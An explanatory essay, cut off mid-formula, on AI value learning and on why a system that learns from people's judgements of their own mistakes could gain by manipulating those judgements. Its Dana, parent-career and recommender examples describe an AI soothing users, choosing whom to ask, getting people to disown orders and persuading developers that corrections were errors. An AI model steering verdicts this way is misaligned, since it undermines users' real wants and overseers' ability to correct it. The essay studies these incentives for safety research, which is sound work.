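# Incentives for a value learner to manipulate human judgements of rationality

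## Why would a system that learns what people want need their verdicts on their own mistakes?

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a machine could infer what people want from what they do and say, so that nobody has to write those wants down in advance. A value learner is a system that makes these inferences and acts on them, for example by recommending a film, booking a journey or, some day, helping to run a company. But people do not always choose what they want. They forget, misjudge, give in to temptation and plan badly, so a value learner has to decide which of their choices expressed a want and which were mistakes. The obvious way to find out is to ask people for verdicts, which are their judgements of whether a choice, usually their own, was a mistake.

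Asking people to judge their own choices is risky when the system that collects their verdicts also acts on them, because it can influence what people say. It may score better by changing the verdicts than by serving the wants they were meant to reveal. This risk would hardly matter if the system could infer people's wants from their behaviour alone, but there are good reasons to think it cannot.

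Programmers have usually told machines what to aim for by writing a reward function, which gives situations, actions or whole histories a numerical score meant to describe what someone wants. Hand-written reward functions go wrong in ways their writers did not foresee. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program trained to get a high score never finished the course because it could collect more points by going round in circles, crashing as it went. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine instead watches a person act and looks for the reward function that would explain the actions.

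To infer what a person wants from their actions, the machine needs some idea of how they choose. Most methods model people either as picking the best available action or as noisily rational (Boltzmann-rational), meaning that they make a mistake less often the worse it would be for them. Random mistakes average out over enough observations, but systematic ones don't, and psychologists have catalogued a great many of those.

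### One choice, two explanations

A man sets his alarm for half past six, presses the snooze button three times and misses his train. He may have wanted the sleep more than the train, or he may have wanted the train more but given far too much weight to the next ten minutes when the alarm went off. A helpful machine would silence the alarm in the first case and move it across the room in the second.

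Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper that appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference the following year, put this ambiguity into mathematics. They describe a person by three objects:

- The policy, written π, is the full description of what the person does in every situation.
- The reward function R is what the person wants.
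- The planner p is the process, biases included, that turns a reward function into behaviour.

A planner-reward pair (p, R) explains a person's behaviour π if applying the planner p to the reward function R produces exactly that behaviour, so that p(R) = π. At least two such pairs explain the behaviour of the man with the alarm. He could be planning faultlessly and want to sleep, or he could be planning short-sightedly and want to be on time.

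The setup gives the machine full knowledge of the environment and of the man's policy, including what he would do in situations that never come up. The machine can therefore predict everything he will do, and watching him longer would teach it nothing. Its only remaining task is to choose a pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the behaviour places no restriction on the reward function. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This holds because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the observed policy. Conversely, for any planner capable of producing the policy, some reward function will make it do so. An observer can therefore assume any wants and find a pattern of irrationality that explains the man's behaviour, or assume how rational he is and find wants that explain it.

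Observing more mornings does not help. Suppose the man sets the alarm every evening without fail, which looks like good evidence that he wants to get up. The sleep-loving explanation still fits if R also includes a liking for setting alarms or pressing snooze. Most people would find that far-fetched, but nothing in his behaviour counts against it, because it predicts the same evenings and mornings.

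A machine that acts on the wrong pair can do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a lower bound on the worst case from earlier work on corrupted reward signals. Whatever the machine does, its actions fall short of the best possible under some reward function that fits everything it has seen, and the shortfall is at least half the largest that any policy could suffer under any reward function.

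Inverse reinforcement learning also has an older ambiguity that is easy to confuse with this one. Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits more than one reward function, since doubling every reward or adding the same constant to each changes none of their choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the modern form of the result, showing that in a standard model of near-optimal choice, behaviour determines the reward function except for a term that depends only on the agent's state. Rescaling is harmless because it preserves the order of preferences, and researchers can often remove the remaining ambiguity by watching the agent in more environments or adding a convention. The ambiguity about irrationality remains however many environments the machine watches the person in, and it extends to reward functions that have nothing in common.

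### Why simple explanations do not help

Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper explaining why a machine can't solve this problem by choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as a scientist normally would. They begin with three pairs they call degenerate, which explain any policy but which nobody would accept as an account of a human being.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair amounts to for the man with the alarm | Which of his choices were mistakes |
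|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | He wants nothing and simply behaves as he does | None |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants, at each moment, exactly what he does | None |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He does, at each moment, what he least wants | All |

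They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A very short program can turn the simplest pair that explains the behaviour into the policy, since it only has to apply the planner to the reward function. Another short program can turn the policy into any of the pairs in the table by appending a zero or adding a loop that searches for the highest-scoring action. The shortest program for each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest pair. How much longer depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could represent the sensible explanation with a single symbol. The result holds for languages in which these basic operations are short, which includes ordinary ones.

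The same reasoning leads to a worse case. Define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p applied to −R gives back p(R), and the pair (−p, −R) explains the behaviour exactly as well as (p, R) does. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so a preference for short programs gives no dependable reason to pick one pair over the other. Suppose the sensible account of our man is that he wants to catch the train and is short-sighted in the mornings. The negated account is that he wants to miss the train but plans, just as short-sightedly, as if he wanted to catch it. A machine that picked the negated account would try to bring about what he most dislikes.

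The paper also claims that the explanation people would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones. This claim has weaker support, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They point out that a sensible pair has to include how far the person falls short of their own wants in every situation, which takes a lot of numerical detail. They add that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

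None of this quite shows what it needs to, because a sensible pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, which is also very complex. If brains work by running something like a planner on something like a reward function, the shortest program for the policy might use that pair, and the degenerate pairs, which are built out of the policy, would then be slightly longer. The laws of physics are complicated too, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is a poor guide to them. But this objection applies only to the conjecture. Even if it is right, the margin between a sensible pair and its rivals may be only a few symbols and depend on the choice of language, which makes it a weak basis for deciding what somebody wants.

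Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time along with its length still favours the indifferent planner. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours the one that is zero everywhere, and limiting only the complexity of the planner favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but it would still allow a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half.

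Examining how a person reasons, as well as how she acts, might help show what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house that only four tens could beat. She may call because she wants the money and has estimated Bob's cards from the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the four tens. The two reward functions are opposites, but they lead to the same action. If we could read the program Alice runs and found a step labelled as an estimate from the odds, we would know she wanted the money. But this works only if the labels mean what they seem to mean, and nobody has labelled the parts of a brain this way.

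### The missing assumption

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes constantly, and often agree. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation. People use these assumptions to choose between planner-reward pairs that predict the same behaviour, so the assumptions themselves cannot be inferred from behaviour.

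Armstrong (2017), in the blog post *Normative assumptions: regret*, goes a step further and counts such assumptions as part of the definition of a person's reward function. An observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another if it is more likely under the first. Two pairs with the same policy assign the same probability to any observed behaviour, so nothing the person does can count for or against a normative assumption. A designer who builds one into the machine therefore defines "what this person really wants" for that machine. The designer could build it in as a starting bias towards some pairs, or as an extra adjustment made with each observation. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but one is sometimes easier to compute.

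A commenter under the post objected that this takes for granted that there are no facts about value beyond what we stipulate. Someone who believes in such facts can accept the mathematics and still hold that a normative assumption is true or false, even though observing the person could never reveal which. The designer has to pick an assumption either way. If the pick is bad, the believer in such facts would say the machine is wrong about what the person wants, while Armstrong would say we have given it a definition that we ourselves would not endorse.

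The anchoring bias shows how strong the shared assumptions can be. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. Almost everybody calls this a bias. Armstrong (2017), in *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, reports never having heard anyone argue that people simply value owning things at prices close to numbers they have recently heard. Yet the behaviour alone is consistent with such a preference, and a person who enjoyed being anchored could rationally pay for the pleasure.

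Armstrong compares three versions of a thought experiment to find out where the judgement of rationality comes from. In the first, the subjects hear a random number and then make an offer. In the second, the seller insults or compliments them first, and they offer more after a compliment. In the third, they also know that the whole exchange will be broadcast to the world. Each time, something other than the goods shifts the price. Armstrong calls the response to the random number a bias, the response to the public insult perfectly rational, and the response to the private insult something in between, because we care about public humiliation but not about random numbers heard in a calm room. On this view, a judgement of rationality is mostly a judgement about what ought to be irrelevant, and a record of someone's behaviour does not contain that judgement.

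People agree that anchoring is a bias, but they don't agree about every behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, that people within one culture disagree over a famous puzzle about gambles, and that verdicts shift with argument or with the order of the questions. Even when people agree that anchoring is a bias, a machine can't learn from that alone how large the bias is. Anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a usable planner would have to include that difference.

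### Taking regret at its word

A designer who accepts all this and wants to build in a normative assumption might naturally start with regret. When people say "I shouldn't have done that", they seem to be telling us both what they wanted and that they failed to get it. Armstrong uses a small example to see how much we gain by assuming that expressed regret is true.

Someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone as a present. Afterwards this person says either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". We observe the whole policy: happy after the sword, unhappy after the phone. The machine treats the sentences as bare actions that mean nothing in themselves, and it describes the person's possible wants with four numbers:

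- α is how much more the person wants the sword than the phone (negative if they prefer the phone).
- β is how much they like saying "happy" as opposed to "unhappy", whatever they got.
- γ is an extra liking for saying "happy" that applies only after the sword.
- δ is the same extra liking after the phone.

Suppose there are only two planners, a fully rational one and an anti-rational one that always does the worst thing. If the person is rational, saying "happy" after the sword means that β + γ is at least zero, and saying "unhappy" after the phone means that β + δ is at most zero. If the person is anti-rational, both inequalities flip.

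Neither condition contains α. The person had no influence over which present arrived, so their behaviour shows only which sentences they like to say and when. The machine's evidence is consistent with their loving the phone and having an odd habit of speech.

If we also assume that statements of regret are true, the person's complaint about the phone means that α must be zero or more, so they want the sword at least as much as the phone. This settles the question we cared about, which the full policy had left completely open.

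It is still unclear whether the person is rational, because the anti-rational planner also fits if α is zero or more and the other inequalities are reversed. That planner describes someone who wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but gets the lie wrong every time.

We can learn more by letting the person act before the present arrives. If they try to get the sword and later say they wanted it, that suggests a rational planner, whereas dodging it and later saying the same suggests an anti-rational one. Planners that are rational about getting swords and anti-rational about speaking, or the reverse, would also fit, but they are more complicated. If we repeat variants of the experiment, a preference for simple explanations starts to help us tell the planners apart, which it could not do before we made the normative assumption.

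Context also affects whether people say what they mean. A person who has just unwrapped a present from a beloved but formal relative will say they like it, whether or not they do. The sincerity of a statement of regret depends on who is listening, what is at stake and whether the gift is the real subject. An assumption with exceptions for all these cases is no longer simple, so complicated biases again become hard to tell from real wants. Armstrong rates the regret assumption as only partly right, and adds that a machine that relied on it alone might set out to minimise regret. Another commenter imagined a disorder in which people regret every choice they make, so that their regret carries no information about what they want.

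### How far modest assumptions get

The main reply is that the theorem only rules out learning without any assumptions, and researchers can make some. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how little a machine could assume and still learn what people want. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A machine that explains this with the wrong bias, such as an excessive taste for immediate reward, might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

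Shah and colleagues had a neural network learn the planner from data instead of choosing a bias in advance. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption alone does not avoid the theorem's result, since a person who always acts against their own goals is also consistent. So they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the machine already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

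The researchers tested this on simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid with seven squares that gave or took away reward. Some were short-sighted, some overconfident or underconfident, and some prone to temptation, and each kind also had a version with random noise. They then planned optimally for the inferred reward function and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

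| What the machine assumed about the person | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Planner learned, with wants known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Planner learned, starting from near-optimal | 85.0% to 86.4%, depending on the training schedule |
| Planner learned, with no such start | −3.9% to 2.6%, depending on the training schedule |

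Learning a simulated person's bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. Shah and colleagues still called their findings mixed, because neural networks plan imperfectly. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered about 86% or 87%. The researchers judged this loss to be much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That seems a little harsh on their own method, since the exact planner averaged only 71.9% over the full range of simulated people.

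The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to verdicts. Without the near-optimal start, performance falls to roughly nothing, as the theorem suggests it would. The modest assumption was normative, and nearly all of the success depended on it. The alternative is to know what the person wants in some tasks, but somebody has to supply that knowledge.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) extends this line of work to people who do not yet know what they like. It gives the example of a film recommender whose user tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The user's early choices are poor evidence of what they want, because they are still finding out. The recommender observes only the choices, not how much the user enjoyed them, so what it can infer about their preferences depends on how it assumes they learn.

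If the machine assumes only that the user is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that their average loss of reward from bad choices shrinks towards zero over time, it can find the user's favourite option but provably little else. It can find the favourite by assuming that the user's latest choice is the best option. It can't learn much more because users with different preferences can behave identically for ever. A user who always picks thrillers might like only thrillers, or might like every genre equally. A machine that knew only the favourite would have no basis for choosing among the other genres when no thriller was available.

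The machine can learn much more from a user who becomes noisily rational as they learn. Such a user sometimes picks the second-best genre, and picks it more often than the third-best, so the machine can infer from the frequencies how much each genre is worth to them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the user's own errors shrink fast enough, the machine's average error tends to zero too. But the machine must know how noisy the user is, and they concede that this model does not capture the bounded rationality of real people. Under both assumptions the mistakes also fade with practice, so neither accounts for a mistake that someone has kept making for twenty years, such as pressing snooze.

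Two other papers from the same year deal with mistakes that persist. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer rewards from several people, none of whom needs to be close to optimal. The method is given an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best behaviour. It keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit, so each new person can only narrow the set. If the people vary enough, the remaining reward functions come close to those for which ideal behaviour is best. But this guarantee requires every declared figure to be a valid upper limit, because the method may discard the true reward function if one is too low. Each limit is a judgement about how mistaken somebody is, and it comes from a source other than the observed behaviour.

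*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that an observer who sees only a user's choices may have no way to tell whether the user is biased. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail, and a biased user misperceives some of the outcomes at a fixed rate. For every biased user, there is an unbiased user, in a world where the options have different odds of success, whose choices follow exactly the same probabilities over any length of time.

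They found a way around this problem for one kind of bias. The observer can distinguish an unbiased user from one with strong confirmation bias, who discounts bad news about a favourite, by forcing an option to fail repeatedly. The unbiased user gives the option up, while the biased user keeps choosing it. The same test can be useless for detecting a fixed misperception. It also works only because the observer already knows that the user is one of two types and how each type learns, so it too depends on a prior assumption about the planner. The test also requires the observer to interfere with the user's experience rather than only observe it.

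Estimating wants and errors together can still be worth doing. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, using language models playing three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. Their method estimates a model's values together with several kinds of error, including limited foresight, a habit of repeating the last move and occasional random lapses. They warn that an analyst who assumes perfect maximising will mistake errors of reasoning for preferences. Their method predicted unseen choices better than versions that assumed optimal planning. But when two explanations predict the same choices, predictive accuracy cannot decide between them, and the result depends on which errors the method allows.

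Somebody has to supply the list, the limit, or the tasks in which the wants are known, and the natural source is the people whose wants are in question. Asking the man with the alarm whether snoozing was a mistake would tell the machine something it could not learn from watching his mornings. Armstrong sees a regress in this. People lie, flatter themselves and have biases about their biases, so the machine needs to know which of their verdicts to trust. It could ask people whether a verdict was soundly made, but those second-order verdicts are open to the same doubts. If they come from different people, then some people's biases affect how other people's biases are judged. Armstrong suggests that researchers first pick out the emotions and personal narratives they think matter, train the machine to recognise those, and only then let it interpret what people say. The machine would still ask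 people questions, and their answers would still shape its estimate of what they want.

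## How could the system gain by changing those verdicts?

Suppose Dana says they want to write a novel but spends most evenings watching television series. At the end of the month, an assistant will ask Dana whether those evenings were a mistake, then spend the next month serving whichever want the answer supports. If Dana says yes, the assistant adopts a reward function that values the novel. Novels are hard to help with, so it can score at most 2. If Dana says no, it adopts a reward function that values watching series, and it can score 10 by lining up good ones.

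Left alone, Dana would say yes with probability 0.8, so the assistant expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6.

Suppose the assistant instead spends the last week of the month reassuring Dana that everyone needs rest and hardly anyone finishes a novel. This takes 1 point of effort and cuts the probability of a yes to 0.2. The assistant now expects 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.4, roughly double what it expected before, although it has become no better at serving either want.

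Subtracting one total from the other gives the general condition. Let Δ be the amount by which influence raises the probability of the verdict that lets the system score higher, G the gap between the best scores attainable after the two verdicts, and c the score the system gives up to exert that influence. The system gains Δ × G − c, so it benefits from influence whenever Δ × G > c. For Dana, Δ × G is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, well above c = 1.

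The condition contains no term for what Dana really wants, so the assistant gains the same amount whether Dana is a frustrated novelist or just feels guilty about a harmless pleasure. If the scores were reversed, with 10 points available for the novel and 2 for the series, the assistant would gain by making Dana feel worse. Raising the probability of a yes from 0.8 to 0.95 would be worth 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 points, which is still more than the cost.

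*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that fits the same inequality. A child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The mother will say banker, which can score 10, and the father will say doctor, which can score 1. Asking the mother subtracts 1 point whichever career the child ends up with. Asking her instead of the father raises the probability of "banker" from 0 to 1. The scores differ by 9, and 1 × 9 > 1, so the child asks the mother.

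Influencing a verdict may lower the system's score only once, while the gap adds to the score for as long as the verdict guides the system. If Dana's answer settled the next five months, soothing would be worthwhile even if it lowered the score by 20, because the gain would be 5 × 4.8 = 24. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a recommender whose user, Bob, hates conspiracy videos until he has seen some. The first one scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist comes out ahead from the third video. They also prove a general result for simple models in which a person can change from one reward function to another but not back, and each moment is scored by what the person wants at that moment. If the average score after the change can beat the best average without it, every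 optimal policy causes the change once the system plans far enough ahead.

Dana's assistant had only two wants to choose between. A more capable system could search through everything a person might come to endorse and steer them towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point about a machine that can override a person's behaviour. The machine may assign only a small probability to the person now really wanting the new thing, but it can choose something so easy to maximise, and so harmless to the old wants, that the override still increases its expected reward.

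### Why score the future this way?

The assistant's arithmetic depends on scoring each possible future by the reward function it would hold in that future. Designers could instead have it judge every future by what it believes now, but that approach has a different problem.

The blog post *Cake, or death!* describes a hypothetical machine that assigns equal probability to the hypotheses that it ought to give people cake and that it ought to kill them. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer first without penalty. Judged by its present beliefs, the cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths are worth 1.5. Asking would lead to either outcome with equal probability, for an average of only 1, so the machine causes the deaths without asking.

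Judging each future by the reward function held in it fixes this. A cake now counts in full if the programmer has said "cake", so asking is worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 and the machine asks. But if it has worked out that the programmer would say "cake", asking is worth only 1. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because under this design only the spoken answer changes the machine's values, so it avoids the question again. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, adds the opposite case, in which a machine that could make three cakes or cause one death would give up some utility to have "cake" confirmed.

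The rule that makes a system willing to learn therefore also gives Dana's assistant its reason to soothe her, so designers can't avoid the problem by going back to the simpler rule.

### Putting two wants on one scale

The gap of 8 compares points for novels with points for television, and nothing Dana does or says determines how much one is worth relative to the other. A designer could multiply the novel reward function by five without changing how it ranks the options. Both reward functions would then have a maximum of 10, so the gap would disappear and soothing would only lose the system 1 point.

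*Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposes adjusting each utility function according to the policies the agent can actually follow. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* lists standard ways to do this, such as fixing each function's maximum and minimum, or its maximum and mean. Either method would give Dana's two wants the same top score.

Equal top scores remove the incentive only if they match what the system can achieve at the time of the verdict. Suppose the designer sets both to 10 at the start of the month, but the local writing course fills up by the end, so the assistant can reach only 6 for the novel. The gap is 4, and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 is still more than the assistant would lose by changing the verdict. The designer could recalculate the scales continually, but then the assistant would lose nothing by letting the course fill up, since it could still get full marks for a want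 it had almost no chance of satisfying.

Rescaling also changes what the assistant does when no manipulation is involved. *Probabilities, weights, sums* points out that if a system will learn nothing more about which reward function is right, a reward function's weight and its probability play the same role. On the original scale, an assistant that could not ask Dana anything and was 80% sure that she wanted the novel would still serve the series, because 0.2 × 10 is greater than 0.8 × 2. On the new scale it would serve the novel. That seems better here, but the same rescaling gives a passing whim as high a top score as a lifelong ambition. Choosing a scale means judging how much each want matters, and a designer who chooses one only to remove an incentive may judge wrongly.

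Rescaling also leaves the assistant able to influence the verdict. Armstrong and colleagues show that if a learning process is riggable, meaning that the learner can shift the expected outcome by its own actions, it remains riggable after any reversible rescaling of this kind. Rescaling can remove the gain from steering the verdict in a particular case, but a change in circumstances, such as a broken laptop or a good new series, can restore it.

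### Three routes to an easier verdict

The system gains by soothing Dana because they then endorse something that is easy to provide. Carroll and colleagues describe the same effect in a case where Alice asks her assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. During training, the assistant scored better by easing her worries about health than by continually encouraging good habits, so it supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied and no longer counts a burger as a lapse.

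An assistant could also get people to disown preferences that are hard to satisfy. If Dana comes to see the novel as a silly fantasy, the assistant is left with the easier preference for the television series, even if it never praised television.

People can disown an order in the same way. Suppose Dana tells the assistant to stop planning their evenings. If the assistant can later get Dana to say "I was just in a bad mood", it can treat the order as a mistake rather than as evidence of what Dana wants. This is more worrying than soothing talk about television, because people rely on such orders when a system has already learned the wrong thing. The manipulation would also be hard to spot, because people do give orders they regret, and a machine that served an irrational person well would sometimes have reason to disobey such orders.

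*Human Control* (2023) contains a game in which a machine can manipulate an operator before the operator asks for one of three options. In one version, manipulation makes the operator ask for the wrong option in a predictable way, while in the other, the operator asks for the right option even when manipulated. If the machine assigns the first version a higher probability, its best policy by its own estimate is to manipulate the operator and then correct for the distortion. If the second version is the real one, the machine "corrects" an accurate request and takes the wrong action.

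The person who takes back a correction might also be a developer. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, expect developers to refine a system's normative assumptions by trial and error, because nobody could write them all out in advance. Until the developers finish, some of the system's aims are wrong, and it may achieve its current aims better if the refining stops. It could therefore gain a lot by persuading a developer that the last correction was an error.

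Changing someone's general standard of what counts as rational would have the widest effect. Instead of discussing television, the assistant might persuade Dana that nothing people do willingly after a hard day's work can be a mistake. This would settle the question about the series and also excuse the late-night shopping and the skipped runs, without the assistant having to mention them. At the extreme, the standard becomes "whatever I do is what I want", which is Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner, under which no choice is ever a mistake. The assistant could then get the maximum score by letting Dana carry on as before.

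A changed standard would also weaken the obvious safeguard of asking Dana to judge the original verdict, because Dana would apply the new standard to that judgement too.

### The leverage of one verdict

Suppose the assistant's record shows Dana watching series on 25 evenings and writing on 5. One explanation is that Dana wants to write but gives in to temptation when tired, so the 25 evenings were lapses. Another is that Dana chooses fairly rationally and prefers television, but occasionally writes for a change. If both explanations predict the same evenings, the record isn't evidence for one over the other.

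A verdict can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the assistant starts at even odds between them and treats a "no" from Dana as nine times as likely under the second as under the first. A "no" then moves it to 90% confidence that Dana prefers television. Watching Dana for another hundred evenings would leave it at 90%, because both explanations predict what it would see equally well.

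Gorman and Armstrong assume that a person's behaviour and planner together determine their reward function, leaving aside preferences that could never affect any action. If the behaviour stays the same and the inferred planner changes, the inferred reward function must change too. Gorman and Armstrong compare normative assumptions to the few labelled examples in a mostly unlabelled dataset. A value learner may have years of Dana's behaviour and only a handful of verdicts to interpret it with, so each verdict has a large effect on what the learner infers.

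The effect can spread beyond television. If the assistant assumes that people plan in much the same way across similar tasks, as Shah and colleagues did in their experiments, then a verdict that Dana was not giving in to temptation in the evenings also makes temptation a less likely explanation for the shopping.

None of this has to show in Dana's behaviour. Dana watches as much after the soothing talk as before. To mislead a learner that relied on behaviour alone, the assistant would have to change what Dana did each night.

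The assistant gains less by influencing one verdict if it has many independent ones. An answer Dana gave after being soothed would count for less among fifty that Dana had given over several years, some of them to other people. Changing Dana's general standard avoids this limit, because it shifts all of Dana's later answers together.

### When the incentive arises

A system has an incentive to change verdicts only when four conditions hold, and Dana's assistant meets all four. A system that learns once from verdicts already on file fails at least two.

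| Condition | Dana's assistant | A system that learns once from stored verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| People give their verdicts after the system has had a chance to act | Yes, at the end of the month | No |
| The system's planning or training credits earlier actions with what it scores after the verdict | Yes | Perhaps, but no action leads to a different verdict |
| The system can influence what people say | Yes, by soothing talk | Not in the verdicts it learns from |
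| Some verdicts allow higher scores than others | Yes, 10 against 2 | Perhaps |

Armstrong and colleagues note that learning a reward function and optimising for it usually happen at different stages. The problem they describe arises when one system does both at once. Receiving evidence over time is not enough to cause it. In the work of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a predictor watches a person who is still learning to act well, so its evidence arrives over time, but it only observes, and nothing it infers changes what the person does next.

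Stored data protects a system only until developers collect more. After people have lived with the system for a year, their new verdicts may reflect its influence, and developers may train the next version on them. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may not free someone whose preferences a system has already shifted. Bob the conspiracy theorist would ask the new version to keep showing him the same kind of videos. This can happen even if no version gains by influencing its successor. If developers also keep whichever version ends up with the most satisfied users, they bring back some of that incentive.

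A cautious learning rule can also let a system influence what it learns. The blog post *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a machine that consults two guards, one honest and one a liar, and takes a guard's word as the truth only once it is certain which one is honest. If the machine expects the honest guard to name the harder goal, it can stop just short of certainty and never ask, or use the delay to take control of the guard.

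Influencing human judgements may take little effort. Armstrong lists several ways a machine could sway answers, including choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, and framing a question as a convenient hypothetical. *Proper value learning through indifference* adds that a machine could bias its own conclusions just by choosing the order in which it processes the evidence. If Dana is more forgiving at eleven at night than at breakfast, the assistant can shift her verdict with almost no effort by asking later, so even a small gain from a different verdict gives it an incentive to do so.

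Value learning also gives the system some of the skill it needs, because a system that learns someone's biases in order to discount them could use the same knowledge to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated recommenders that each chose one of 1,000 new videos a day for 150 imaginary users. One recommender knew both the users' tastes and their weaknesses, and aimed only to get its videos watched to the end. It succeeded about 77% of the time, compared with about 46% for a recommender that always picked the video the user would like best. On a scale where 0 is the value of doing something else, the first left users at about −2.4 and the second at about +3. The first recommender had a fixed goal that did not depend on human verdicts, so the simulation shows only how much knowing users' weaknesses helps a system whose goal differs from theirs.

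The system need not intend any of this. Armstrong and colleagues trained a simple agent by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how well each action turns out in each situation. The agent moved around a small grid that contained money, a stethoscope and two parents, and each step lowered its score by 0.1. Either parent, if asked, would have told it to become a doctor, which could score 1. Until it asked one of them, the scoring rule gave half weight to banking, which could score 10. The agent learned to walk straight to the money without asking, for a score of 4.9. The walk was worth −0.1 by the standard that both parents would have named. The agent had no plan to deceive anyone and no model of what parents are, and it avoided them because doing so had led to higher scores.

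A conversational assistant could learn to soothe people in the same way. If its tone varies and reassuring conversations happen to score higher, training will reinforce reassurance. But training can only reinforce what the system has tried, and Carroll and colleagues point out that a system can't carry out a form of influence in training if it takes more steps than the training horizon. That makes a month-long campaign harder to discover than a well-placed remark just before the question. They suggest that chatbot flattery can arise from something close to this kind of brief influence, since people rate an answer after reading it and give a better rating to one that wins them over.

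## What separates learning from verdicts from steering them?

Dana's assistant adopts a new aim whenever Dana answers its question, whether or not it spent the previous week soothing Dana. A system that learned honestly would also adopt a new aim, so the change alone doesn't show manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues instead looked at how a system's own actions affect the reward function it ends up with. They give two conditions, one stricter than the other, for calling a process learning.

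The learner in their model takes a fixed number of actions and makes an observation after each one. The full list of its actions and observations is a complete history, h, and each reward function R scores complete histories. A learning process ρ assigns a probability ρ(R | h) to each reward function R after each complete history h. For Dana's assistant, after any history in which Dana says yes, ρ could give probability 1 to the reward function that values the novel, and after any history in which Dana says no, to the one that values television.

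Almost anything counts as a learning process under this definition, including a machine that writes "television" on a slip of paper and then takes its goals from the slip.

The learner tries to maximise the score of its history according to the reward function it holds at the end, which is the objective that made Dana's assistant willing to ask questions in the first place. In symbols, a policy π of the learner is worth

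V(π) = Σ P(h | π) × Σ ρ(R | h) × R(h),

where the first sum runs over complete histories and the second over reward functions.

Because R scores the whole history, a verdict at the end also determines how much the learner's earlier actions were worth. The blog post *Reward function learning* describes a robot that can cook or wash and can set its own task by pushing a lever. Its best plan is to cook two pizzas and then push the lever to "cooking". The trip to the lever earns nothing by itself, but it makes the pizzas count. Verdicts about mistakes can be exploited in the same way because they are about the past. If Dana's verdict also scored the month before it, an assistant that had filled that month with television could get credit for all of it by getting Dana to say the month was well spent.

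### Steering by choosing whom to ask

The child can score 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. They will adopt the first career a parent recommends and treat that answer as final. Whether this counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents before asking. Armstrong and colleagues compare three such beliefs.

| What the child believes before asking | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The learning process is |
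|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the bottom row, the child chooses a career by choosing a parent. To state the condition that this violates, let

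e(h) = Σ ρ(R | h) × R,

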